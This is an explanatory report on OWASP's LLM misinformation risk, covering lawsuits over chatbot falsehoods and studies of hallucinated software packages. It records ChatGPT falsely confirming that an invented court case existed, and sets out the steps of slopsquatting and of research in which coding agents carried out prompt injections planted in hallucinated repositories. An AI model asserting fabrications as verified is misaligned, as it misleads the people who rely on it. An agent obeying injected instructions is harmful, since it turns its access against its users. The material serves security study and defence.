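# Misinformation and Overreliance in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM09:2025)

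## What the OWASP entry says and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

"Misinformation" is ninth in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. The list ranks security risks in software that relies on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines misinformation as false or misleading model output that appears credible. It also covers people who act on such output without checking it.

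The name can be confusing because misinformation ordinarily means false claims that people spread to one another, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. In OWASP's sense, one wrong answer to one customer counts as misinformation, even if nobody spreads it or intends to deceive.

### How OWASP makes the list

OWASP's GenAI Security Project bases the list on the judgement of people who work in the field. Around the launch of the 2025 edition, in November 2024, OWASP counted over 500 experts in the project and over 110 supporting companies. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" and, in its press release, welcomes new sponsors, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is an executive at Exabeam, another security company. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, advised readers to keep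 both of Wilson's roles in mind. Some of the people who shape the ranking work for firms that sell defences against the risks it ranks, though the ranking may still be right.

OWASP (2026) calls the list a "community-driven guide" on its download page and offers no certificate or audit procedure for it. According to the anonymous reference page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the list describes risks and does not set control baselines, so an organisation cannot derive a test plan directly from it. In the misinformation entry, for example, OWASP warns against launching a medical chatbot "without ensuring sufficient accuracy" but gives no accuracy threshold. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim to "comply" with the list.

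### Hallucination, overreliance and automation bias

Hallucination is fabricated model output that reads as fact. Overreliance means trusting wrong output and accepting it without checking. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

If a shop's chatbot invents a 90-day refund period, that is a hallucination. A customer who buys because of it, without checking the shop's terms, has overrelied on the chatbot. Another customer who reads in the terms that the period is 30 days, but still trusts the chatbot, shows automation bias. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, and haste is another.

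LLMs produce fluent falsehoods because they write one small piece of text at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything before it, based on what they learned from their training text. The likely continuation is usually true if the training text repeats a fact often, but when the fact is rare or absent, the model has still learned what form an answer should take. A court citation, for instance, has two party names, a volume number, a page and a year, and a model can fill in each one plausibly even if no such case exists. The false citation reads as smoothly as a real one, so readers can't tell from the writing that it is false.

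OWASP says hallucinations occur when models "fill gaps in their training data using statistical patterns, without truly understanding the content". The explanation doesn't need the claim about understanding. OWASP adds that biased training data and incomplete information can also cause misinformation.

### The 2025 entry

OWASP calls misinformation a "core vulnerability" that can lead to security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability. It treats overreliance as a related issue that makes the damage worse, because users base decisions on incorrect data without checking it.

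The entry then gives four types of example. For factual inaccuracies, OWASP cites the Air Canada chatbot that gave travellers wrong information, for which a customer successfully sued the airline (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*). For unsupported claims, it cites ChatGPT's invention of court cases, a problem that *Mata v. Avianca* made famous. Under "misrepresentation of expertise", it describes a model that gives an illusion of understanding a complex topic. Its example, which fits that heading loosely, is of chatbots that implied the evidence on certain health questions was uncertain when it was not, leading users to think that unsupported treatments were still under debate.

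In the last type, unsafe code generation, a model may recommend a real software library that has security flaws or a library that does not exist. These faults need different remedies because a developer can look up the known flaws of a real library, whereas anyone can publish a library under the made-up name.

In OWASP's first attack scenario, attackers question popular coding assistants until they find package names that the models often invent. They then publish malicious packages under those names in widely used repositories. Developers who trust the assistant install the packages, which gives the attackers unauthorized access. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

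The other scenario has no attacker. A company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough, patients come to harm, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP attributes the failure to insufficient oversight and reliability.

Against all this OWASP recommends eight measures, here in its order:

1. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): fetch relevant, verified documents from trusted databases at the time of the question and have the model draw on them in its answer.
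2. Model fine-tuning: train the model further, or use embeddings (numerical representations of text), to improve its output. OWASP also puts two other techniques here: parameter-efficient tuning, which adjusts only a small share of the model's parameters, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps.
3. Cross-verification and human oversight: encourage users to check output against trusted outside sources, have people fact-check critical information, and train those reviewers not to overrely on the model themselves.
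4. Automatic validation: use tools that check key outputs by machine, above all where the stakes are high.
5. Risk communication: identify the possible harms and tell users about them plainly.
6. Secure coding practices: set working rules that keep vulnerable code suggestions out of the product.
7. User interface design: build interfaces that encourage responsible use, with content filters, labels on AI-generated content, and specific statements of what the system is and is not for.
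8. Training and education: teach users the limits of LLMs, independent verification and critical thinking, with specialised training for particular fields where needed.

Retrieval, fine-tuning and automatic validation apply to the model's output. Risk communication, interface design and user training are meant to change how people use that output. Human oversight and secure coding are meant to catch errors before they cause harm. OWASP does not rank the eight mitigations by effectiveness or report a measured effect for any of them.

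### What changed from 2023

The 2023 edition also ranked this risk ninth but called it "Overreliance". OWASP's *LLM09* of that year listed misinformation as one result of overreliance, along with security breaches, miscommunication and legal trouble. In 2025 OWASP made misinformation the risk and overreliance something that aggravates it, so the entry placed the fault in the model's output rather than the user's trust.

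OWASP changed the entry's title from "Overreliance" to "Misinformation", but changed its substance less. The 2023 text already opened by describing a model that "produces erroneous information and provides it in an authoritative manner", and in one of its scenarios a developer installed a malicious package after a model suggested a library that did not exist. But the new title makes the problem seem less the fault of a careless user and more the fault of the product, and so of the company that built or deployed it.

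Six of the eight measures in the 2023 list remain in the 2025 list with modest rewording. OWASP added RAG at the head of the list and user training at the end. It dropped the advice to compare several answers to the same prompt and filter out inconsistent ones, using voting or self-consistency. It also dropped the advice to break a complex task into subtasks and give each to a separate agent, a model that works on its part independently. The 2025 text gives no reason for either omission. Comparing answers catches errors that vary from one run to the next, though a model may repeat the same error every time.

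OWASP's 2023 wording covered "people or systems" that trust false output, but its 2025 definition of overreliance mentions only users.

### The 2026 edition

OWASP published its next list in early August 2026, and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the new definition covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The definition again includes systems that rely on model output, as the 2023 entry did, but these systems now have far more power to act. A program that calls tools, writes production code or instructs other programs can pass on a false statement without a human reading it first. In OWASP's words, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The recommended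 measures have also shifted toward preventing wrong actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they include grounding output in authoritative and current sources and verifying claims before the system acts on them.

The ranking method also changed, since earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone. For 2026, Wilson told the software security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. The final ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one-quarter to the incident data. The project leaders kept the data's share low because they regard the list as a product of consensus and think a single noisy year of data should not override that consensus.

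Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it was near the top by recorded incidents. OWASP wrote in the 2026 document that "the vote and the data parted ways in specific, useful places", and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary that quotes the document at several points, identifies this gap as the widest on the list. Misinformation's seventh place therefore depends on how the two measures were weighted, and readers who trust one measure more than the other have reason to rank it higher or lower.

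The new order also changed the numbering, as the list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* confirms. A policy or contract that cites "LLM09" without a year is now ambiguous:

| Edition | Code for this risk | What number 09 means | What number 07 means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | LLM09 | Overreliance | Insecure Plugin Design |
| 2025 | LLM09:2025 | Misinformation | System Prompt Leakage |
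| 2026 | LLM07:2026 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Misinformation |

Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, now number 09, covers flaws in how RAG systems store and search documents. It is easy to confuse with the misinformation entry because RAG is also the first remedy for misinformation in OWASP's 2025 list.

### Is false output a security vulnerability?

A sceptic can object that this risk does not belong on a security list. A vulnerability usually means a weakness that an adversary can exploit, and normally one that somebody can locate and patch. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer is an unreliable product, like a faulty calculator. On this view, the people responsible for product quality should handle the problem, and giving it to a security team broadens "security" to include every software defect.

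OWASP's package scenario partly addresses this. If a model invents the same package names often enough for an attacker to predict them, the attacker can exploit the error in the strict sense, without access to the model's maker or to the victim's systems.

The medical chatbot scenario is harder to defend on those terms. OWASP concedes that the scenario involves no attacker, and it relies on a broader idea of security that includes financial and reputational harm to the company. This has some precedent, since security engineers protect the integrity of data against accidents as well as sabotage. But integrity usually means that nobody has improperly altered the data, whereas a hallucinated answer was wrong from the start. The sceptic seems to be right about this scenario, at least by definition.

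The 2026 argument about wrong actions only partly closes the gap. In Invicti's hypothetical example, a coding assistant reports a non-existent flaw as critical, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. This wastes the engineer's time but is not a breach. The case for a security label is stronger when the model has permissions, because it can then delete files it has wrongly identified as obsolete. Even then, much of the danger comes from the permissions, which OWASP covers separately under "Excessive Agency", third on the 2026 list.

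OWASP can also cite the incident record, but a count of incidents cannot settle a question of definition. One source was a database of AI harms, which would likely include failures that no attacker caused, so a high count for misinformation may partly reflect the project's choice of sources. Nobody can convert the 6,639 incidents into a rate either, because the number of answers the systems gave is unknown.

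OWASP's treatment of prompt injection, its top-ranked risk, gives another reason to doubt the incident data. In a prompt injection, text that a model reads changes its behavior in ways the developer did not intend. This risk would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone, but OWASP kept it first, arguing that teams fight it so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. OWASP may well be right. But if defensive effort can lower the count for prompt injection, visibility can also raise the count for misinformation, since an invented court case in a public filing is easy to notice. The incident data are still decent evidence that practitioners underrate misinformation, but weak evidence of how much.

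For an organisation that deploys a model to users, the "vulnerability" label mostly affects which department pays for the eight measures and does little to limit liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's advice without having to consider whether the error was a vulnerability.

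## Cases: invented citations, wrong chatbot advice and defamation

When false model output causes harm, a court may hold one of three parties responsible: the user who relied on it, the deployer that offered the model to users, or the developer that trained it. Most recorded cases concern users, and most of those began with a court filing, since the opponent and the judge both have reason to check every citation in one.

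### The user: invented citations in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT. He had never used it and thought it was a "super search engine".

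According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point and got general statements without case law. He then asked for supporting cases, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. Because Schwartz could not practise in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases.

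Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April he swore to an affidavit, written by Schwartz, with excerpts of the supposed decisions attached. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real judges and carried the docket number of a different case. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The supposed decision began with a wrongful-death claim, switched to a complaint about an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion.

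Schwartz testified that he had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and still could not imagine that ChatGPT had invented it. If that is true, he showed automation bias. Castel did not fully believe him, and found that Schwartz knew the case probably did not exist and avoided confirming it. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases.

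Schwartz did not admit the source of the cases until 25 May. On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely identified as the author of one of the six invented decisions.

Castel wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. Because he had raised sanctions himself, without a request from Avianca, he had to find bad faith, and sloppy research alone would not have been enough. He found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the March filing without any inquiry, swearing to an affidavit without any basis, and lying about the vacation. He found that Schwartz did so by keeping quiet about the failed search and then giving misleading explanations. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

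*AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal-data company that analysed his file. That is about five new entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

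The United States accounts for 1,492 of the entries. People without a lawyer make up 885 of these (59%) and lawyers 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The database does not identify the tool in 466 of the 587. Some of the rest name products sold specifically to lawyers, so a firm that bans only ChatGPT would address only part of the problem.

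Some of these 2,184 entries record only a warning, not a punishment, and Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries. Among the 158 with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000, less than the *Mata* penalty.

However, the largest sums have grown. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon with orders in December 2025 and March 2026, the sum reached $110,204.38. Lawyers had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported, and the court called this a coverup. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm.

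A Colorado disciplinary judge had already suspended a lawyer in November 2023 after he falsely blamed an intern. Courts still give weight to candour, as Castel did. The Ninth Circuit wrote that disclosure and an apology might have led to a lighter sanction for the lawyers in *Lnu*.

### The deployer: wrong advice to customers

Unlike a lawyer preparing a filing, a customer on a company's website has no professional duty to check the information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and the same day Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's site. The site's chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied within a week and spent months asking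 for the refund. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a wrong statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

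Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline was in effect treating the chatbot as, in Rivers's words, "a separate legal entity". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website. He also rejected the defence based on the link because the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another.

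The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages may be $10 too low, because the two fares in the ruling add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used a total of $1,630.36.

OWASP's summary of the case refers to travellers in the plural and to operational disruptions, but the ruling concerns one traveller and mentions no such disruptions. More importantly, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older system with scripted answers. *Moffatt* is therefore weak evidence about language models, though it is good evidence that a deployer is responsible for what its chatbot says.

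The decision is also a limited precedent. Business Law Today notes that a tribunal, not a court, made it. The airline defended itself poorly, relying on its contract terms without supplying a copy. A company that documents its terms might do better, though it would still have to explain why a customer should have doubted the company's website.

In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that MyCity, New York City's chatbot for business owners, was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The city added warnings but kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he planned to shut it down, partly to save money.

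In April 2025 some users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that switching computers logged them out. The company's support bot told them by email that a policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and some users had announced they were cancelling by the time a co-founder apologised. Cursor's case is a clearer example of hallucination than Air Canada's, and the company lost customers without being sued.

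### The developer: defamation

A model can also harm someone who never used it. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open his link. After further attempts, it described a non-existent lawsuit in which the group's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that this was false, and according to the ABA Journal he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

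OpenAI won in May 2025, before trial. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the order on each of its grounds, any one of which would have been enough:

- The output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen repeated warnings. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's client alert, adds that he had the real complaint to compare it with.
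- Walters did not prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's place would have done. His argument that it was negligent to release a product that hallucinates would, in the court's view, have made OpenAI liable however much care it took. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to avoid errors industry-leading.
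- Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not get punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction.

In their *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters's lawyers had used the warnings against OpenAI, arguing that a company that keeps telling users its statements may be false must know it is spreading falsehoods. They compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. The comparison has some force, since such an admission does not usually excuse a gossip, but it fits a listener who believes the story better than it fits Riehl, who doubted the story and checked it. Goldman seems right that the case was so weak that it teaches little about when developers are liable.

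Plaintiffs with stronger facts are now suing Google. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued in March 2025 over false statements that the state's attorney general had sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after seeing this in Google searches. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have evidence that readers believed the output and that it suffered a loss, both of which Walters lacked.

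The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements, many of them false accusations of sexual assault or other crimes. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google*, 2026). She distinguished *Walters*, which the Georgia court had decided only after the parties had gathered evidence. She had no record of which warnings Google had shown to whom, so she postponed considering the disclaimers. Starbuck also alleges that he complained to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. If he did, that would bear on actual malice and set the case apart from *Walters*, where OpenAI had no such notice.

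The Delaware decision is weaker than it sounds, however. At this stage, the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true if they were possible. One allegation is that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. That output could easily be another hallucination, and Starbuck will need better evidence later. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta (Claims Journal, 2026) after a settlement in August 2025, so that case produced no ruling on Meta's liability.

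A court in Munich went further in May 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had linked two German publishing companies to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) sets out the reasoning. German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it summarised the results in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had not made the false claims. The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the contested statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

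Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees this as part of a convergence, since courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under different statutes. He concludes that any company that places a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. That conclusion is too strong for now, because the Munich order is preliminary, Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management, and the Hamm case can still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google is also both developer and deployer, so these rulings don't settle a developer's obligations when another company runs its model.

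The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried a different legal route. In March 2025 it filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. Under noyb's theory, the man does not have to prove that anyone believed the output or that he lost money, and a disclaimer does not make false data accurate. A data protection authority can order corrections and impose fines, but it does not award damages.

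### Why disclaimers worked in Georgia and not elsewhere

OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Riehl's claim, but Air Canada's link to the correct rule did not help it against Moffatt. This is largely because Riehl doubted the output and lost nothing, whereas Moffatt believed it and bought tickets. The Moffatt ruling also records no general warning about the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much weight such a warning would carry.

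The legal questions also differ. In a negligent misrepresentation claim, the court considers whether the customer's reliance was reasonable, which a warning beside the answer could affect. In a defamation claim, it considers what a reader would have understood, even though the person harmed is someone else. This had an odd result in *Walters*, where warnings addressed to Riehl defeated Walters's claim even though Walters had no part in the conversation.

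Google similarly argued in Munich that informed users know not to trust AI output blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that the overview carried no visible warning and read as complete in itself, and that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to verify every link. This reasoning is a problem for any deployer that advertises a chatbot as a quick source of answers and then argues that customers should have looked elsewhere.

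Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects the Georgia court's reasoning to become harder to defend as people trust these systems more. A deployer would be unwise to rely on a disclaimer alone, especially where customers spend money based on the answer.

### What court and press records can tell us

These records are good evidence that false output causes real losses, and they give some idea of who bears them. Lawyers are penalized for filing invented citations, and *Moffatt* suggests that companies are liable for wrong advice their chatbots give customers. No court has yet awarded damages against a developer in the defamation cases described here.

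We cannot determine from these records how often any of this happens. Charlotin counts only cases in which a court dealt with the problem, and nobody knows how many filings with invented citations went unnoticed. The rise in entries involving lawyers from 14 to 207 in a year could be due to more use of AI, more suspicious judges or more thorough collecting, and is probably due to all three. The database probably also misses many instances of lawyers misdescribing real cases, because someone has to read the cited case to notice the error.

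Wrong advice to customers is probably even less visible, because no opponent checks it. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued an $880 claim for more than a year. Most people would likely have given up, so their losses would not appear in any record.

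## Measurements of model output: invented packages and technical mitigations

Invented software packages are easier to count than false citations or wrong advice to customers. Researchers can ask a model thousands of coding questions, extract every package name from the answers and look each one up in a public registry. They can use the same method to test several of OWASP's technical mitigations.

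### How slopsquatting works

Developers install ready-made packages from a registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, by typing a short command with the package's name. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, divides the attack from OWASP's first scenario into six steps:

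1. The attacker asks one or more models many coding questions and collects the package names that don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under each of those names.
3. Later, a developer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question.
4. The model writes code that requires the invented package.
5. The developer runs the install command, which now fetches the attacker's package.
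6. The attacker's code runs on the developer's machine, either during installation or when a program first loads the package.

Registration is free, so the main expense is querying the models, and Churilov estimates that a sweep of five models cost about $1,160.

In typosquatting, the older attack, an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from that of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype it. Typing carefully or pasting the command protects against typosquatting, but not against slopsquatting, where the command the developer copies already contains the wrong name. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting".

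An invented name can also spread after a model has produced it only once. The security company Aikido traced the npm name react-codeshift to an apparent blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first appeared in a batch of 47 model-written "skills" (instruction files for AI agents), which people then copied. Eriksen (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*) registered the name in January 2026 to keep attackers from taking it. By then, 237 GitHub repositories referred to it. The package Eriksen registered was empty but soon began getting downloads.

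### How often models invent package names

Spracklen and colleagues set the baseline in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), which tested 16 models released up to mid-2024. According to Churilov's summary, they generated 576,000 code samples and found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and the models produced 199,840 answers in total. In November Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two lookup methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it.

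The five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name. None of the five beat the best model of 2024, though all did slightly better than that year's average for commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the others at 4.8%. That is far below the 2024 average for open models, but DeepSeek V3.2 is a leading model and that average included much weaker ones. Churilov warns that smaller open models may still perform as they did in 2024.

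These rates depend heavily on the questions. The models Churilov tested invented 2.3% to 3.1% of packages on the two sets of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and 4.8% to 5.4% on the two sets written by a model. Hillah and colleagues found a rate near zero on a benchmark of realistic Python tasks, and many errors only on questions about obscure or made-up libraries. The published rates could also be too low, because Spracklen's questions have been public since January 2025 and newer models may have trained on them. They could be too high for the many coding agents that now have web search, because Churilov tested models without it.

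Invented package names are most useful to an attacker when several models share them. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 88 on PyPI and 16 on npm, so registering one of them could reach users of four AI companies. More than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package name, so slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap. By Churilov's counts, the 104 names make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker can't register all 104, because PyPI blocks some names and four of the npm names are in a namespace that belongs to an existing project.

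### How many invented names become malicious packages

Of the 2,282 names, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. Churilov had mistakenly published the list of shared names on 30 April, but this caused no visible increase in registrations: one of the 104 exposed names was registered, compared with 24 of the other 2,178. However, the groups were small, and the comparison could only have detected an increase to about 10% or more.

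One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers also register such names to protect people, so a registration alone does not prove an attack.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had been used for malware. Churilov calls these natural targets, which seems too strong for the 13 on npm, because the registry has put its own placeholder packages under those names. The other ten were on PyPI, where the malicious packages are gone and have not been replaced.

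These rates allow a rough estimate of exposure. Suppose a company's developers receive answers that mention packages 100,000 times:

- At a 4% invention rate, 4,000 of those mentions are of packages that didn't exist when the model was tested.
- If somebody has since registered 1% of the invented names, about 40 mentions lead to a stranger's package.
- If one in 25 of those packages is malicious, one or two mentions lead to malware.

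The result could be wrong by a large factor. The 4% is a share of mentions, while the 1% is a share of distinct names, so multiplying them is valid only if people register common and rare invented names equally often. A competent attacker would choose the common ones. If attackers held all 104 shared names, about 1,700 of the 4,000 invented mentions would lead to them, rather than 40. The one-in-25 figure also rests on a single confirmed case. The result could also be too high, because many suggestions never lead to an installation and a package registered in month five can't harm anyone in earlier months.

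### HalluSquatting: a demonstrated attack on agents

When an agent installs software by itself, there is no developer who might notice a strange name. In July 2026, Spira, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* with what they call adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting, using code repositories and agent skills instead of registry packages.

A user who wants an agent to clone (download a copy of) a GitHub project often gives only the project's name. The full address also includes the owner's account name, which the agent has to look up or guess. If the model tends to hallucinate an account that doesn't exist, an attacker can create that account and put a project there containing a prompt injection, meaning instructions addressed to the agent.

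Spira and colleagues first asked six models directly for the clone command. The models got the owner wrong 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. This is probably because most of the newer projects appeared after the models' training data ended. Many wrong answers named accounts that already belonged to someone else, but 27% of the answers about newer projects named an account that an attacker could have registered.

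The researchers then registered one such account and tested six coding assistants, with 20 trials per configuration. The assistants fetched the planted project and carried out its instructions in 20% to 65% of trials. In a similar test with invented skills, OpenClaw and two other general-purpose agents did so in 40% to 100% of trials, with 10 trials per configuration.

These results are strong evidence that the attack works from start to finish on real products. They are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it, because there were few trials and the coding test used one project whose owner the models usually misidentified.

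### The August 2026 npm campaign

In early August 2026, an attacker published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* eventually counted 788. Each package downloads malware as soon as a program loads it. The attack's link to AI hallucination is weak.

Despite its title, the OpenSourceMalware report refers only to names that "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". It describes no test of whether any model produces those names, although such a test would be easy to run. Loupia (2026) presented the suspicion as fact in the headline *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) instead describes typosquatting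 on well-known packages.

Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes package names that a program had apparently assembled from recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), and doesn't mention hallucination. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion, which OpenSourceMalware shares, that the campaign grew out of an earlier one based on dependency confusion. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a public package under the name of a company's private one, hoping that the company's software will fetch the public one instead. This explanation is unproven, but it seems to fit better than hallucination because the names look like parts of a payment company's internal software and the malware contains the addresses of Russian financial firms.

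The one malicious registration in Churilov's data is better evidence of slopsquatting, because a model demonstrably generated the name before the attacker registered it. The attacker may still have come up with the name without a model's help.

### Automatic validation and secure coding

The obvious automatic check is to confirm that a package exists in the registry before installing it. This catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it. After that, the check passes and the developer installs the attacker's package.

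It can also approve a harmless package that is the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of packages that models invent, and all four existed on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last released in 2012, while the PDF tool is called tabula-py.

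Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a second check for package names that do exist. They trained a classifier to sort packages into real and suspicious, using ten features of a package's name and registry record. About half of the 179 names their system flagged in model output were missing from PyPI, and the rest were registered. They conclude that an existence check alone would have caught only half of the problem.

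That overstates the case, because their system collects names from import statements, which load a package in code, as well as from install commands, and a package's import name can differ from its install name. "PIL" accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on registered names, yet importing PIL is the correct way to load the image package Pillow. Some of these flags are therefore probably false alarms. Churilov removed such cases before counting.

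Hillah and colleagues used a more cautious detector, which estimates the probability of a problem from details such as a package's age, number of releases and author description. Across 1,734 code samples, it raised ten flags that the registry check had not, all about two packages. It put the probability of a problem at about 30%, and the researchers stress that both packages may be legitimate.

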